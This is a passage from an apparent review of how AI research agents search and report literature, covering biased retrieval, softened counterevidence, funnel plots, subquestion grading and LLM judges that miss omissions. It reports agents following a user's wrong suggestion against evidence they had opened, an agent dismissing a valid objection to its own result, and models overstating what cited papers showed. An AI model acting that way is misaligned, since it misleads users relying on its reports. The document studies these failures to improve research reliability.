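The two GPT models often didn't find the counterevidence. Qwen3-Next usually had it in the search results but opened it less often. The last three models nearly always retrieved it and opened it about as often as before, yet gave more wrong answers. Even when MiniMax M2.5 had opened a document supporting the right answer, it followed the user's suggestion in about 45% of runs. Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 4.6 showed no detectable loss of accuracy, so agents can avoid this problem.

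The experiment probably exaggerates the retrieval problem. Its search tool matched keywords, so an agent that checked the user's suggestion by searching for the person's name would mostly get documents containing that name, even if it wasn't biased toward the suggestion. The agent also only had to find one fact, which is simpler than weighing the findings of many papers.

Early results can have a similar influence. In a separate test, Xiao and Yu showed agents the same first page of results but swapped the positions of the documents supporting the right and wrong answers. Putting the document that supported the wrong answer first raised the share of wrong answers by 7.6 to 66 percentage points in nine of ten models. When the models received all the evidence in full, without having to search, the order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten. The effect seems to depend on working through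 search results, although the two conditions also differed in other ways.

*Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the ranking of search results affected which real medical studies AI agents read. The researchers scored 3,169 studies behind 200 review questions on a scale from −1 (strong evidence that the treatment lowers an outcome) to +1 (strong evidence that it raises it). Two fairly small models, Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo3-7B, then searched the studies for four rounds. Switching which side's studies ranked first changed the average score of the studies the agents read by 0.24. The researchers also tested a public agent, Open Deep Research, on 36 questions from another collection. Each pair of runs began with the same query and differed only in the ranking, but by the fourth round 64% of the pairs were using different queries. An agent that finds supportive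 papers first may therefore search for more of them. Real search engines seldom sort results this cleanly by conclusion, so the usual effect is probably smaller.

An agent can also read a contrary result and soften it in writing. This happened in the syntheses that overstated agreement in the Spanish plume literature, which were written with every article available. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* describes a clearer case from an experimental task. An agent running DeepSeek-V4-Pro said it had refuted a hypothesis because no model exceeded 85% accuracy on data the agent had generated. In its discussion, the agent considered whether these data might be harder than real data, called this plausible, and then dismissed it for reasons unrelated to their difficulty. The agent's own earlier version of the task had produced 100% accuracy.

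### Searching for refutations

The simplest countermeasure is to tell the agent to look for evidence against its current answer. Xiao and Yu tried this on models that had received the wrong suggestion. GLM-5's accuracy rose by 30.1 points, although it opened counterevidence hardly more often. Qwen3-Next opened counterevidence much more often and gained 23.0 points. MiniMax M2.5 also opened more of it, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points. The number of contrary papers an agent opens therefore doesn't reliably show whether it has taken them into account.

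Such instructions don't suit every model. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven setups, using older models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models had to guess a hidden rule about three numbers by proposing triples and learning whether each one fitted. Every setup mostly proposed triples that fitted its current guess, and made only 0.14 to 0.72 tests that contradicted the guess for each test that confirmed it. The researchers then tried two prompts from psychology. One asked for a triple opposite to the last in some respect, and the other asked the model to track both the rule and its complement. Average success rose from 42% to 56%, but these figures match the average for the six setups that reason at length before answering. In the other five, the second prompt lowered average success from 19% to 13%.

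For a literature survey, the instruction needs to be more specific. In the invented example, the agent could search for the drug's name with phrases such as "no benefit" and "failed to replicate", check the papers that cite each important trial for replications and criticism, and look up every cited paper in a retraction database. These searches work best when a paper's disagreement is explicit. A null trial may have the same kind of title as a positive one, such as "A randomised trial of drug X in older adults", so a neutral search for all randomised trials of the drug may find more null results than a search for phrases such as "no benefit".

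Searching for criticism through citations can also fail. *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking* argues that once a false claim is established, citation bias also works against the papers written to correct it. The agent also depends on a search engine that can find unexpected claims. *Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026) tests search on documents that a language model edited to contradict what other models would expect. Keyword search and search by meaning performed differently, but the paper didn't confirm that the edited claims conflict with what models have learned.

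An agent that searches only published papers will miss unpublished trials. Trial registries help because researchers often register a trial before they know its result. This is how the antidepressant analysis could follow trials that never appeared in a journal. If a registry entry has no results, the agent can't learn from it what the trial found, but it can report that the trial exists.

Another safeguard is to require every report to state the strongest contrary result it found and explain why the conclusion still holds. If the agent had all five studies, it would have to write that one found −0.05 and was as precise as the study that found 0.40. But this requirement doesn't ensure that the agent answers the objection fairly. The DeepSeek-V4-Pro agent did state the right objection to its result. A requirement to recalculate the estimate with the contrary studies included would be harder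 to satisfy with a weak argument.

### Correcting for a one-sided search

If a system has a full list of candidate studies and a record of how likely the agent was to open each one, it can partly correct for the agent's choices. The method that Xiao and colleagues propose first predicts every candidate's result and then adjusts the average prediction using the studies the agent actually read. Before any smoothing, and for a single opened study, the formula is

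estimate = average prediction + (actual result − predicted result) ÷ (number of candidates × probability of opening that study)

Suppose the system predicts 0.25 for each of the five studies, and the agent has a 30% chance of opening each of the three positive studies and a 5% chance of opening each of the other two. If it opens the study that found 0.40, the estimate is 0.25 + 0.15 ÷ (5 × 0.30) = 0.35. If it opens the one that found −0.05, the estimate is 0.25 − 0.30 ÷ (5 × 0.05) = −0.95. Over many searches the estimates average 0.20, because studies the agent rarely opens get more weight. But a single estimate can be far off, so the researchers adjust it towards the average prediction.

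In the medical test, the method reduced the average error by 9.2% compared with averaging only the studies the agents read. With Open Deep Research the reduction was 60.1%, but the predictions alone, which ignored everything the agent had read, reduced the error by about 58%. The method can't correct for studies missing from the candidate list, so it helps much more with one-sided reading than with an incomplete search.

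### Funnel plots

A funnel plot, which shows each included study's effect against its precision, can suggest that other studies are missing. Large, precise studies should lie close to the average, and small ones should scatter evenly and more widely on both sides of it, forming an upside-down funnel. A small study reaches statistical significance only if it finds a large effect, so if null results go unpublished, the published small studies will mostly show large effects and one lower corner of the funnel will be empty.

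Egger's test, which Matthias Egger and colleagues published in 1997, puts a number on the asymmetry by fitting the line

effect ÷ standard error = *a* + *b* × (1 ÷ standard error)

In a symmetrical funnel, *a* should be close to zero. Suppose three studies have standard errors of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 and find effects of 0.175, 0.25 and 0.40. These points lie exactly on the line effect = 0.10 + 1.5 × standard error, so *a* is 1.5 and *b* is 0.10. The less precise studies found larger effects, and a very large study might find an effect of only about 0.10. Three studies are far too few for a real test, and a common rule of thumb is to have at least ten.

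A funnel plot can be asymmetrical even when no studies are missing. Small trials may have enrolled sicker patients who had more to gain, or used weaker methods that inflated the effect. A related method, trim and fill, adds invented mirror-image studies to make the plot symmetrical and then recalculates the average, but it doesn't find any real ones. When an agent has collected the studies, the plot also can't show whether a missing trial was never published or the agent missed it. The plot wouldn't help with the five-study example, because equally precise studies would all lie on one horizontal line.

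### Giving contrary findings the right weight

An agent that must always report the other side may give weak dissent too much weight. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) calls it false balance when a text presents opposing views as equally credible although the evidence clearly favours one. It also notes that interest groups can exploit false balance to spread doubt, as the tobacco industry did.

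A report can avoid false balance by including contrary findings and weighting them by their quality. In the five-study example, giving each side equal weight would mean averaging 0.35 and −0.025 to get 0.16, which is too low because three studies are on one side and two on the other. If the two contrary studies were less precise, with standard errors twice as large, each would count a quarter as much as a positive study, because the usual weight is 1 divided by the square of the standard error. The mean would then be about 0.30, while weighting the two sides equally would still give 0.16.

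A contrary document may be unreliable or even invented, so its precision isn't the only thing to weigh. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* includes instructions for a checker that searches for evidence for and against a document's central claim and looks up whether the cited institution publishes such work. If the checker finds no corroboration, it classes the claim as misleading. This would filter out many fabrications, but it could also discard a sound study that was the first to contradict the others.

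Bishop writes that for a year or two, her talks on the genetics of children's language problems cited three twin studies that agreed with one another and left out a 2005 study that didn't, although she had worked with its authors. She noticed the omission only when she checked the literature for a review. She then looked into why the study's results differed, which she hadn't needed to do while leaving it out, and found a plausible explanation.

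## Detecting parts of the question that were never answered

A skipped subquestion leaves no visible gap in a report, because the agent chooses its headings to suit what it found. Suppose a user asks whether to prescribe a treatment, and the agent never looks for side effects. It would write sections on effectiveness, patients and dose, and the report would look finished. A reader could notice the problem by comparing the headings with the original request, but might miss it if the request didn't mention side effects either.

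Subquestions that a report never answers are often missing from the agent's plan before the search begins. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that plans its report in detail before researching it, and measures how many of a task's requirements the plan covered. A plan from a single writer model covered 54%. Merging three separately written plans raised this to 60%, and a round of criticism and revision raised it to 63%, but another round brought no gain. The agent probably covered some of the missing requirements later, since its finished reports scored 82% to 85% on the full scoring lists, though the two kinds of score aren't directly comparable.

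A more reliable approach is to write a list of subquestions, keep it separate from the report, and check the finished report against it.

### Splitting the question

The list of subquestions should be ready before the first search, so that the search results can't influence it. TREC, a yearly evaluation of search systems run by the US standards institute NIST, used such lists for its long questions in 2025. In the procedure described in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 nano broke each question into at most ten short subquestions with as little overlap as possible. It marked each one as vital (a good answer must address it) or okay (useful but not essential). GPT-4.1 then refined the list, and human annotators reviewed it, editing where necessary. One question, about the social impact of sport, became nine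 subquestions on topics such as athletes' pay, inclusion and advances in equipment.

Some research agents already plan in a similar way. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan et al., 2026) describes two open-source examples. In Nvidia's AI-Q, a separate planner writes an outline and a scoring list, while MS-Agent writes its plan before it runs any web search. The final check is still needed because the agent can leave a planned topic out of the report.

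### Grading each subquestion

Each subquestion then gets one of four grades: answered, partly answered, searched without result, or not searched. A report that names the treatment's common side effects but not how often they occur has partly answered the subquestion about side effects. If the report has nothing on side effects, the grader must check the search record. The grade is "searched without result" if the agent ran suitable queries and found no relevant study, and "not searched" if it ran no suitable queries.

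Simpler schemes don't distinguish between an agent that found nothing and one that never looked. *Hypothesis-Driven Deep Research with Large Language Models* (2026) grades each requirement as covered, partial or missing, worth 1, 0.5 or 0 points, and "missing" could mean either. An agent that never looked needs to search, while one that found nothing should try other wordings and databases, and then report the gap.

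The distinction is easy to draw if the agent labels each search with the subquestion it serves. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (Zendel, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that does this, and a program can send its draft back if any requirement is unresolved. On 17 questions with human-written scoring lists, the agent's reports covered 83% of the vital items, compared with 79% for a plainer agent from the same team. The labeling agent also ran on a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna instead of GPT-5.6 Sol, and cost about $0.04 per report instead of $1.57. But on another 25 questions it covered 63% against the plainer agent's 68%, so the benefit is uncertain.

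The grader also needs a rule for what counts as an answer. In TREC 2025, a subquestion counted as covered if the answer fully supported at least one of the facts listed under it. In the sports example, Upadhyay and colleagues show an answer that partly supported one fact about business influences and didn't support the other, so that subquestion stayed uncovered. The rule excludes vague mentions, but it is lenient because one fact is enough. In the invented example, a single sentence about headaches could cover side effects.

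A stricter grader lists in advance what a full answer must contain. *RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for financial research. One of its questions about an oil and gas company is what advantage the company has over its competitors and whether that advantage can last. A full answer must name the advantage with figures a reader can check, compare it with named competitors, and say what could preserve or erode it. A report that lists production and reserves but compares them with nothing gets credit only for the figures.

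Automatic graders given such a list detect many missing answers. Wang and colleagues deleted every passage that answered a particular question, then had two models grade the reports again. Average scores on the 27 affected questions fell from 0.64 to 0.21 with one model and from 0.57 to 0.19 with the other. But the score did not drop on seven questions with one model and five with the other.

The grader should check the finished report, not the plan or a draft. In one of Zendel and colleagues' runs, an agent wrote a 922-word draft about rules for AI in hiring. During a reviewing step, it was told to add a citation to the opening sentence. The agent returned only that sentence, 21 words long, and the software accepted it as the whole report. Coverage was zero, although the search and drafting had gone normally.

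### Why an average misleads

Suppose two reports answer the question about the medical treatment. Report A fully answers the subquestions on effectiveness, patients and dose but includes no search for side effects. Report B fully answers the subquestions on effectiveness and side effects and partly answers the other two. A full answer earns 1 point, and a partial answer earns 0.5.

| Subquestion | Weight | Report A | Report B |
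|---|---|---|---|
| Does it work? | 5 | Answered | Answered |
| For which patients? | 3 | Answered | Partly answered |
| At what dose? | 3 | Answered | Partly answered |
| What are the side effects? | 5 | Not searched | Answered |
| Plain average | | 75% | 75% |
| Weighted average | | 69% | 81% |

The plain average doesn't distinguish the reports, although only B gives a doctor enough to decide whether to prescribe. The weights follow *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), which scores lists by giving critical items a weight of 5, major ones 3 and minor ones 1. Weighting puts B ahead, but A's 69% still looks decent. It is safer to report the critical subquestions separately (A answers one of two, B answers both) and to call a report incomplete if it leaves any of them unanswered, whatever its average.

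The problem gets worse when the list consists of many small facts. If 28 of 30 required facts concern effectiveness, patients and dose, and the other two concern side effects, a report that never mentions side effects can still score 93%. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, found a similar problem in 60 expert-written scoring lists for professional and command-line tasks. A response that failed one essential requirement and met all the others could keep 95% of the score on average. In 10 of the 48 lists where they could compare weights with importance, the less essential requirements tended to carry more weight. GPT-5.5 generated the five expert roles used to judge which requirements were essential, so these results depend partly on how well a model can stand in for experts.

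Averaging scores within each subquestion, then across subquestions, keeps a subquestion with many facts from outweighing the others. In the 30-fact example, this brings the score back down to 75%. Giving the share of subquestions that the report answers well also helps. *Don't Stop Early* (2026), which scores reports for sales staff on a five-point scale, gives both the average and the share of questions scoring 4 or higher. Four scores of 3 have the same average as two 5s and two 1s, but the share is 0% in the first case and 50% in the second.

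### A ready-made grid in medicine

Medical reviewers already define a question by its population, intervention, comparison and outcomes, so they can base their list of subquestions on those. In the invented example, the subquestion about patients concerns the population, the one about dose concerns the intervention, and the ones about effectiveness and side effects concern outcomes, but none concerns the comparison. The treatment might work better than a placebo but worse than the drug doctors already prescribe, and checking the report against the original list wouldn't show that it ignored this.

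Crossing the elements gives a grid. With the dose held fixed, report A's might look like this:

| Population and comparison | Benefit | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Adults under 65, against placebo | Answered | Not searched |
| Adults under 65, against the usual drug | Answered | Not searched |
| Adults over 65, against placebo | Partly answered | Not searched |
| Adults over 65, against the usual drug | Searched without result | Not searched |

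The skipped subquestion now appears as a whole column. The grid also separates it from a narrower gap, the lack of any trial comparing the two drugs in older patients, which more searching may not fill.

Grids grow quickly. Three populations, three doses, two comparisons and five outcomes make 90 cells, most of them probably empty because nobody has run the trial. Reviewers therefore have to choose beforehand which cells matter for the decision. Grids also suit questions about treatments much better than questions with no intervention or comparison, such as how meteorologists have used the term "Spanish plume".

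### What current agents achieve

*Do RAG Systems Cover What Matters?* (2024) sorted subquestions into core, background and follow-up, and found that You.com, Perplexity and Bing Chat missed around half of the core ones. Newer benchmarks mostly use longer lists of yes-or-no items. *DeepResearch Bench II* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) drew 9,430 items for 132 tasks from expert-written articles, and in January 2026 even the strongest systems satisfied fewer than half of the items. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) has more than 2,500 expert-written criteria for about 100 prompts, some covering requirements that the prompts only imply.

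*LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* gives newer scores on both benchmarks for four research products, one of them its own.

| Product and model | Required facts | Presentation | Stated requirements | Implied requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 42% | 87% | 84% | 70% |
| Claude (Claude Opus 5) | 44% | 81% | 80% | 71% |
| Gemini (Gemini 3.7 Flash) | 42% | 85% | 76% | 60% |
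| LongCat | 46% | 83% | 87% | 80% |

The columns for facts and presentation come from *DeepResearch Bench II*, and those for requirements from *ResearchRubrics*. The reports were well presented but contained fewer than half of the required facts, so good presentation is poor evidence that a report is complete. All four products did worse on implied requirements than on stated ones, so a user who cares about side effects should ask about them explicitly.

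*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measures whether an agent skipped whole directions of research or explored each one too little. Its lists come from Wikipedia and have about 306 items per task, grouped into ten directions. The breadth score gives each direction equal weight, the depth score rewards following a chain of related facts, and the overall score for a task is √(breadth × depth). Claude Opus 5 scored highest of 16 agents, with 57% overall. Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research and an agent running MiniMax M3 had similar overall scores, 46% and 45%, but Perplexity's reports went further into fewer directions, with 40% for breadth and 54% for depth, compared with MiniMax's 44% and 48%.

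A report can score 57% without leaving out 43% of what a user needed. The agents in *DRBench Pro* received a broad request, and no sensible report would mention all 306 relations. Similarly, an expert article contains the facts its author happened to choose, and another good article on the same question would contain different ones.

How complete a report appears can depend as much on the list of facts it is checked against as on the report itself. In TREC's 2026 evaluation, assessors wrote a list of facts for each of 25 questions, and software produced another list for the same questions. According to Zendel and colleagues, the median submission covered 49% of the vital facts on the human-written lists but only 16% on the automatic ones. Their best agents' coverage fell only from about 69% to 65%. Longer reports tended to cover more facts, especially on the automatic lists, so part of the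 difference may reflect length.

### Omissions in the list itself

If the person or model writing the list of subquestions leaves out side effects, report A answers three out of three and scores 100%. This is especially likely when an agent writes its own list, since it will probably overlook the same things when checking the report as it did when planning the search.

Expert reports also leave questions unanswered. Wang and colleagues combined the questions addressed in 3,079 Chinese financial reports into lists for 99 types of research. A single expert report typically covered only 54% of the questions for its type, while three together covered 79% and ten covered 96%. When the researchers scored AI agents using only the questions from one source report, average scores rose by 10.5 points and the agents' ranking changed. Because the lists came from the same reports, the coverage percentages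 don't account for questions that the whole profession neglects.

Checking the items on a list one by one won't reveal a missing item. When Aich and colleagues deleted about half of the requirements from a list, the remaining ones were still rated about as essential on average. Finding what is missing requires comparing the list with the original question. For example, TREC's sports question is about how equipment, training and mindset affect the popularity of different sports, but the nine published subquestions cover this only for equipment. TREC's rules let assessors add a subquestion if they later find a relevant fact that fits none of the existing ones, which could repair such a gap.

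Tkachenko and colleagues search for missing items in two ways. First, a model splits the request into requirements and marks which ones the list covers. This would catch the omission in the sports list, but not a subquestion that the user only implied. Second, a model writes an answer that satisfies everything on the list. A reviewing model, given the request and the answer but not the list, identifies what a good answer would still need, and another call adds the relevant points to the list. If the answer covered effectiveness, patients and dose, the reviewing model would probably identify side effects as missing. Lists from the whole procedure produced rankings of answers closer to those from expert-written lists than other automatic methods did, but the comparison doesn't show how much these two steps contributed.

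A simpler safeguard is to have someone else write a second list from the request alone. One of Zendel and colleagues' agents does this with a separate model call, which is given neither the plan nor the search results and can add up to eight requirements. With this and other planning steps, the agent covered 89% of the vital items on the 17 questions, compared with 79% for the plainer agent. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and it nearly vanished on the other 25 questions. For a survey that will inform a real decision, it is probably worth having a person who knows the subject spend a few minutes reading the list.

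### When nobody has studied the question

An agent can search a subquestion properly, find that nobody has studied it, and still fail to say so. Zyskind (2026) tested this in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, using 40 questions from newly accepted papers on language models. The papers appeared after the models' training, and Zyskind excluded them from the search results, so the questions were still open as far as the models could tell. Zyskind first asked each model, in an ordinary request, to check whether the question had already been studied. Then, in a fresh session, Zyskind gave the model the papers it had found and required a yes or no answer.

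| Model | Judged unstudied when asked directly | Said so plainly in an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 35% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98% | 68% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 100% | 70% |

Most of the other ordinary answers called the question open but said earlier work had covered most of it. For example, GPT-6 Sol began one answer with "Yes—substantially, though your exact setting may still be open", but its direct judgement was no.

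A model that always answered no would score 100% on these 40 questions, so the direct judgements need another test. They were 89% to 99% accurate on a mixture of studied and open questions. The ordinary answers were also much clearer about studied questions, with 88% to 100% plainly stating that the question had been studied when the paper that answered it was available.

Closely related papers seem to cause much of the vagueness. When Zyskind replaced the closest paper with one that shared only the topic, on a separate set of open questions, the share of hedged answers fell from 61% to 33%. The ordinary answers also exaggerated what the cited papers had done. Those for the 40 new questions contained 43 claims that a paper answered the question or came close, and 34 of those claims were wrong. When the models checked the papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34.

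Zyskind's remedy is a fixed template that rebuilds the answer from the direct judgement. It states that judgement first, then uses the model's own check of the closest paper to explain what that paper leaves unanswered. This raised GPT-6 Astra's share of plain statements from 8% to 95%. Asking the models to begin with their judgement did much less, because later sentences still made the question sound partly answered. It raised the average from 52% to 63% in a version of the test where all six models received the same papers. The template also repeats any mistake in the direct judgement. AI models graded the answers. Most of the questions came from machine learning, so the size of the effect may differ in other fields.

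If nobody has studied part of the question, that is a finding the user asked for, so leaving it out is an omission. A report could make this omission even if it cited every relevant paper, for a recall of 100%. If the agent in the invented example finds no trial in children and instead describes a trial in teenagers at length, the subquestion about children will look partly answered. A doctor may then assume some evidence on children exists, and a researcher may decide that a trial in children isn't worth running.

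The agent should still claim only what its search supports. Zyskind had peer review as evidence that the questions were new, but an agent usually has only its own search, which can easily miss relevant work, as the Elicit comparison showed. So the agent should write that it found no trial in children, not that none exists.

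## Why reviewers catch false statements more easily than gaps

A reviewer can read a false statement in the report and refute it with a single source. To show that the report omits a relevant paper, the reviewer has to find that paper, which means redoing part of the search. Someone who only reads the report and checks its citations may find many of its false statements but will hardly ever notice a missing source.

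Suppose the report in the invented example makes 200 factual claims, 10 of them false, and a reader checks 20 at random. The first claim has a 190/200 chance of being true, the next has a 189/199 chance if the first was true, and so on. The chance of finding at least one false claim is therefore

1 − (190/200 × 189/199 × … × 171/181) ≈ 0.66

If 10 of 200 claims are false, a reviewer who checks 50 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. The sample also gives a rough estimate of how many claims are false, since one false claim in 20 checked suggests about 10 in 200.

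The same report leaves out 40 relevant papers. Checking 20 of its claims, or all 200, reveals none of the missing papers, and the result would be the same if 4 were missing or 400. A careful reader might spot a missing paper in the reference list of a cited one, but following references is already a small search. To have the same 66% chance of finding one missing paper, the reader would need to go through about 265 of the 10,000 records the agent never read, which would take more than two hours at two abstracts a minute.

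### What even a perfect reviewer can't confirm

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the difference with an imagined reviewer who can tell without error whether any item they name belongs on a list. The reviewer can't ask about everything outside the list and doesn't know how many items it should contain.

For a literature survey, let R be the papers in the report. Let A and B be two possible sets of relevant papers that agree about everything in R but differ outside it:

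A ∩ R = B ∩ R, but A \ R ≠ B \ R

Checking whether the cited papers are relevant doesn't show whether the report missed others. Suppose a report cites 60 relevant papers and misses 40. A reviewer who checks all 60 will find them relevant, just as they would if the other 40 didn't exist. To discover the gap, the reviewer has to identify at least one of the missing papers, which the agent failed to do. An irrelevant paper in the report is much easier to catch, because the reviewer already has its name and only needs to check whether it is relevant.

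This argument means that neither people nor software can confirm that nothing is missing, but a reviewer may still notice a gap. Someone who knew that 100 relevant papers existed would see that a list of 60 was incomplete, though they couldn't tell from the number alone which 40 were missing.

Repeated checking can therefore make a report more accurate without making it more complete. Suppose there are 100 relevant papers, and a first draft cites 60 of them plus six irrelevant ones. Its precision is 60/66, or 91%, and its recall is 60%. If a reviewer removes the six irrelevant papers, precision rises to 100% but recall stays at 60%. If the reviewer also removes a relevant paper by mistake, recall falls.

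Chen and colleagues saw signs of this in a system that wrote school exercises and answer keys, then criticised its own keys. Over successive rounds, the number of wrong answers in the keys fell while the number of missing ones rose. Among 2,586 fill-in exercises that failed a final check, the evaluator attributed 316 failures to missing answers and 33 to wrong ones. But when the researchers reran the evaluator on the same exercises, it repeated only 25% of its fail verdicts, so the counts suggest at best that missing answers were the more common problem, not by how much.

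### Deleted text

A reviewer can miss an omission even with the original text to compare against. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, and asked for the missing ones. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and code changes from GitHub. The input averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which is short for a current model.

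The score was F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A model that copied the entire original would have perfect recall but a precision of about 10%, so its F1 would be 18%. Of 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with 71.2%, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 69.6%, both using extended reasoning. GPT-4o scored 42.0%. No model scored above 40% on the code changes.

Three of the models also had to find inserted text. They scored close to 99.5% on poems and at least 86% on code. When they looked for deletions, they scored 30% to 74% on poems and 29% to 36% on code. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the inserted lines came from Harry Potter and would stand out in a poem, and even more in code.

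Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each part of a text to other parts. Attention can pick out an odd line but not a deleted one, because a deleted line leaves nothing in the text to pick out. When the researchers put a placeholder wherever they had removed a line, scores rose by 35.7% on average. This fits their explanation, though the placeholders also show how many lines are missing and where. A reviewer would have to know where the gaps are before marking them this way.

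Extended reasoning raised the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet by only 7.9% and used about 8,000 extra tokens per task. The reasoning was often several times as long as the document, perhaps because it included attempts to reproduce the original. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. If that holds for research reports, a single missing trial would be harder to notice than a missing topic.

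These models date from 2025 or earlier, and a newer model that can run code may have no trouble with the task, since an ordinary file-comparison program could do it perfectly. The results are more useful as evidence about how models read. The task is also easier than reviewing a literature survey, because the survey's reviewer has no original to compare it with.

### Planted omissions in a list

Chen and colleagues tested models as reviewers. In each of 240 tasks, a model received a definition, an example sentence and a proposed list of words with that meaning. The correct lists came from WordNet, a database of English words and their meanings. The researchers showed the model a correct list, a list with two wrong words added, and a list with two correct words removed. Each time, the model could propose removing or adding words.

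| Model | Planted extra words caught | Planted omissions recovered | Ratio | Unneeded additions per correct list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 10% | 7.1 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86% | 15% | 5.8 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86% | 38% | 2.3 | 5.5 |

The two smaller models caught extra words six to seven times as often as missing ones. The largest model recovered more of the missing words, but it also added an average of more than five words to lists that were missing none, so some of its successes were probably guesses.

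To allow for guessing, Chen and colleagues subtracted the rate at which a reviewer proposed the same kind of edit to a correct list. They did this with a stronger model, GPT-5.1, and added an easier test. The reviewer saw 15 words, a rule such as "contains a double letter", and a proposed list of the words that satisfied it. It could find any omission by checking the 15 words one at a time.

| Test | Planted error | Caught | False alarms on correct lists | Difference in points |
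|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words and a rule | Extra word | 94.3% | 64.0% | +30.3 |
| Words and a rule | Omission | 63.6% | 54.4% | +9.2 |
| Synonyms | Extra word | 85.8% | 65.4% | +20.4 |
| Synonyms | Omission | 56.9% | 84.2% | −27.3 |

Before the subtraction, GPT-5.1 seems to catch extra words only about 1.5 times as often as omissions. After it, the result for omissions in the easier test can't be distinguished from guessing (95% confidence interval from −1.3 to 19.7 points). In the synonym test, GPT-5.1 proposed additions to complete lists more often than it recovered missing words. The −27.3 for that test is probably too harsh, because WordNet lacks some synonyms and the scoring counted those as false alarms. The easier test doesn't have this problem, because a fixed rule determined which words belonged.

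Longer reasoning narrowed a related gap. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues compared how well models judged whether a single word satisfied a rule with how well they listed all the words that did. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.1 had an F1 of 0.93 for judging and 0.67 for listing. With extended reasoning, its F1 for listing rose to 0.98 and the difference almost vanished. For Claude Opus 4.8, the difference shrank from 0.08 to about 0.04. A model that reasons at length can presumably apply the rule to each word in turn.

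Longer reasoning might help reviewers too, since finding an omission is partly a matter of listing what should be there, but the researchers didn't repeat the planted-omission test with it. Reasoning helped less when no simple rule defined the right answer. When the models had to write tests that would accept every correct version of a computer program, it reduced Opus 4.8's gap from 0.27 to 0.10 and didn't help GPT-5.1. Deciding whether a paper is relevant to a medical question seems closer to writing those tests than to checking for double letters.

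### Missing facts in clinical notes

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* studies longer documents, which are somewhat closer to a research report. They are doctors' notes that AI scribes write from conversations with patients. Developers often check these notes with an LLM judge, another language model that compares each note with its transcript and reports any problems. The researchers checked notes against the transcripts and repaired them, then made flawed copies with one change each. In 293 copies, a fact was missing, such as an allergy to an antibiotic. The other 202 contained an added or altered fact.

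The first measure was how often a judge gave the flawed note a lower score than its correct counterpart, counting a tie as half. Random guessing would score 0.5. Eight versions of the judge, all running the same GPT-family model, scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

In practice, a judge sees one note and has no correct version to compare it with. The best version of the judge that gave a numerical score flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the correct ones, which is little better than chance. Two versions that gave a yes-or-no verdict on completeness flagged over 40% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the correct ones.

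Better instructions didn't solve the problem. Asking explicitly about completeness, asking for a score instead of a verdict, and combining eight answers each slightly improved the comparison between twins, but none made the judge usable on single notes. Automatically rewriting the instructions didn't make it usable either. One judge already in commercial use had been instructed that omissions were not errors. Deleting that instruction didn't help. Telling the judge to report important omissions raised the share it caught from 16.4% to 25.6%, but it still flagged 12.1% of the correct notes.

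The main tests did not let the judges reason, and reasoning helps somewhat. On a subset of the notes, extended reasoning raised one judge's score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67. The choice of model also matters. A judge running Gemini 3.1 Pro caught about 20% of the notes with an omission and flagged only about 2% of the correct ones. But it was still much better at catching added or altered facts, scoring 0.96 on those and 0.68 on omissions. Developers who train agents with such judges therefore reward the agents mostly for avoiding visible errors.

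### What physicians catch

Some of this asymmetry may be specific to machine judges. In a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), 20 primary care physicians edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages (PCMedProject, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). Four of the drafts contained errors, and 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to correct them adequately, according to epocrates. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports that the physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each.

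This evidence is thin because the study had only 20 physicians. The difference between 25% and 35% of them catching an error is two people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate asymmetry between false statements and omissions. People also miss many omissions in other settings. In one study that the same paper cites, clinicians found about half of the omissions in a text, even with the source beside them.

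The result is compatible with the logical argument, because physicians know from training what a reply to a patient should contain and can notice when a warning about a dangerous symptom is missing. The expert who spotted the missing microphone test in the first example presumably already knew about the test. A reader who is new to a field doesn't know what to expect, and such readers are probably the most likely to ask an agent for a survey.

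### Turning a gap into something to check

A model can work from expectations too, if it writes them down before it reads the note. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* describes a procedure that does this in separate steps. One model call lists the medically important facts in the transcript, about 39 on average, without access to the note. A second call removes duplicates and unsupported items and grades how serious it would be to omit each remaining fact. A model then reads the note for the first time and checks whether it includes each fact. The procedure flags the note if any critical fact is absent, and names the fact.

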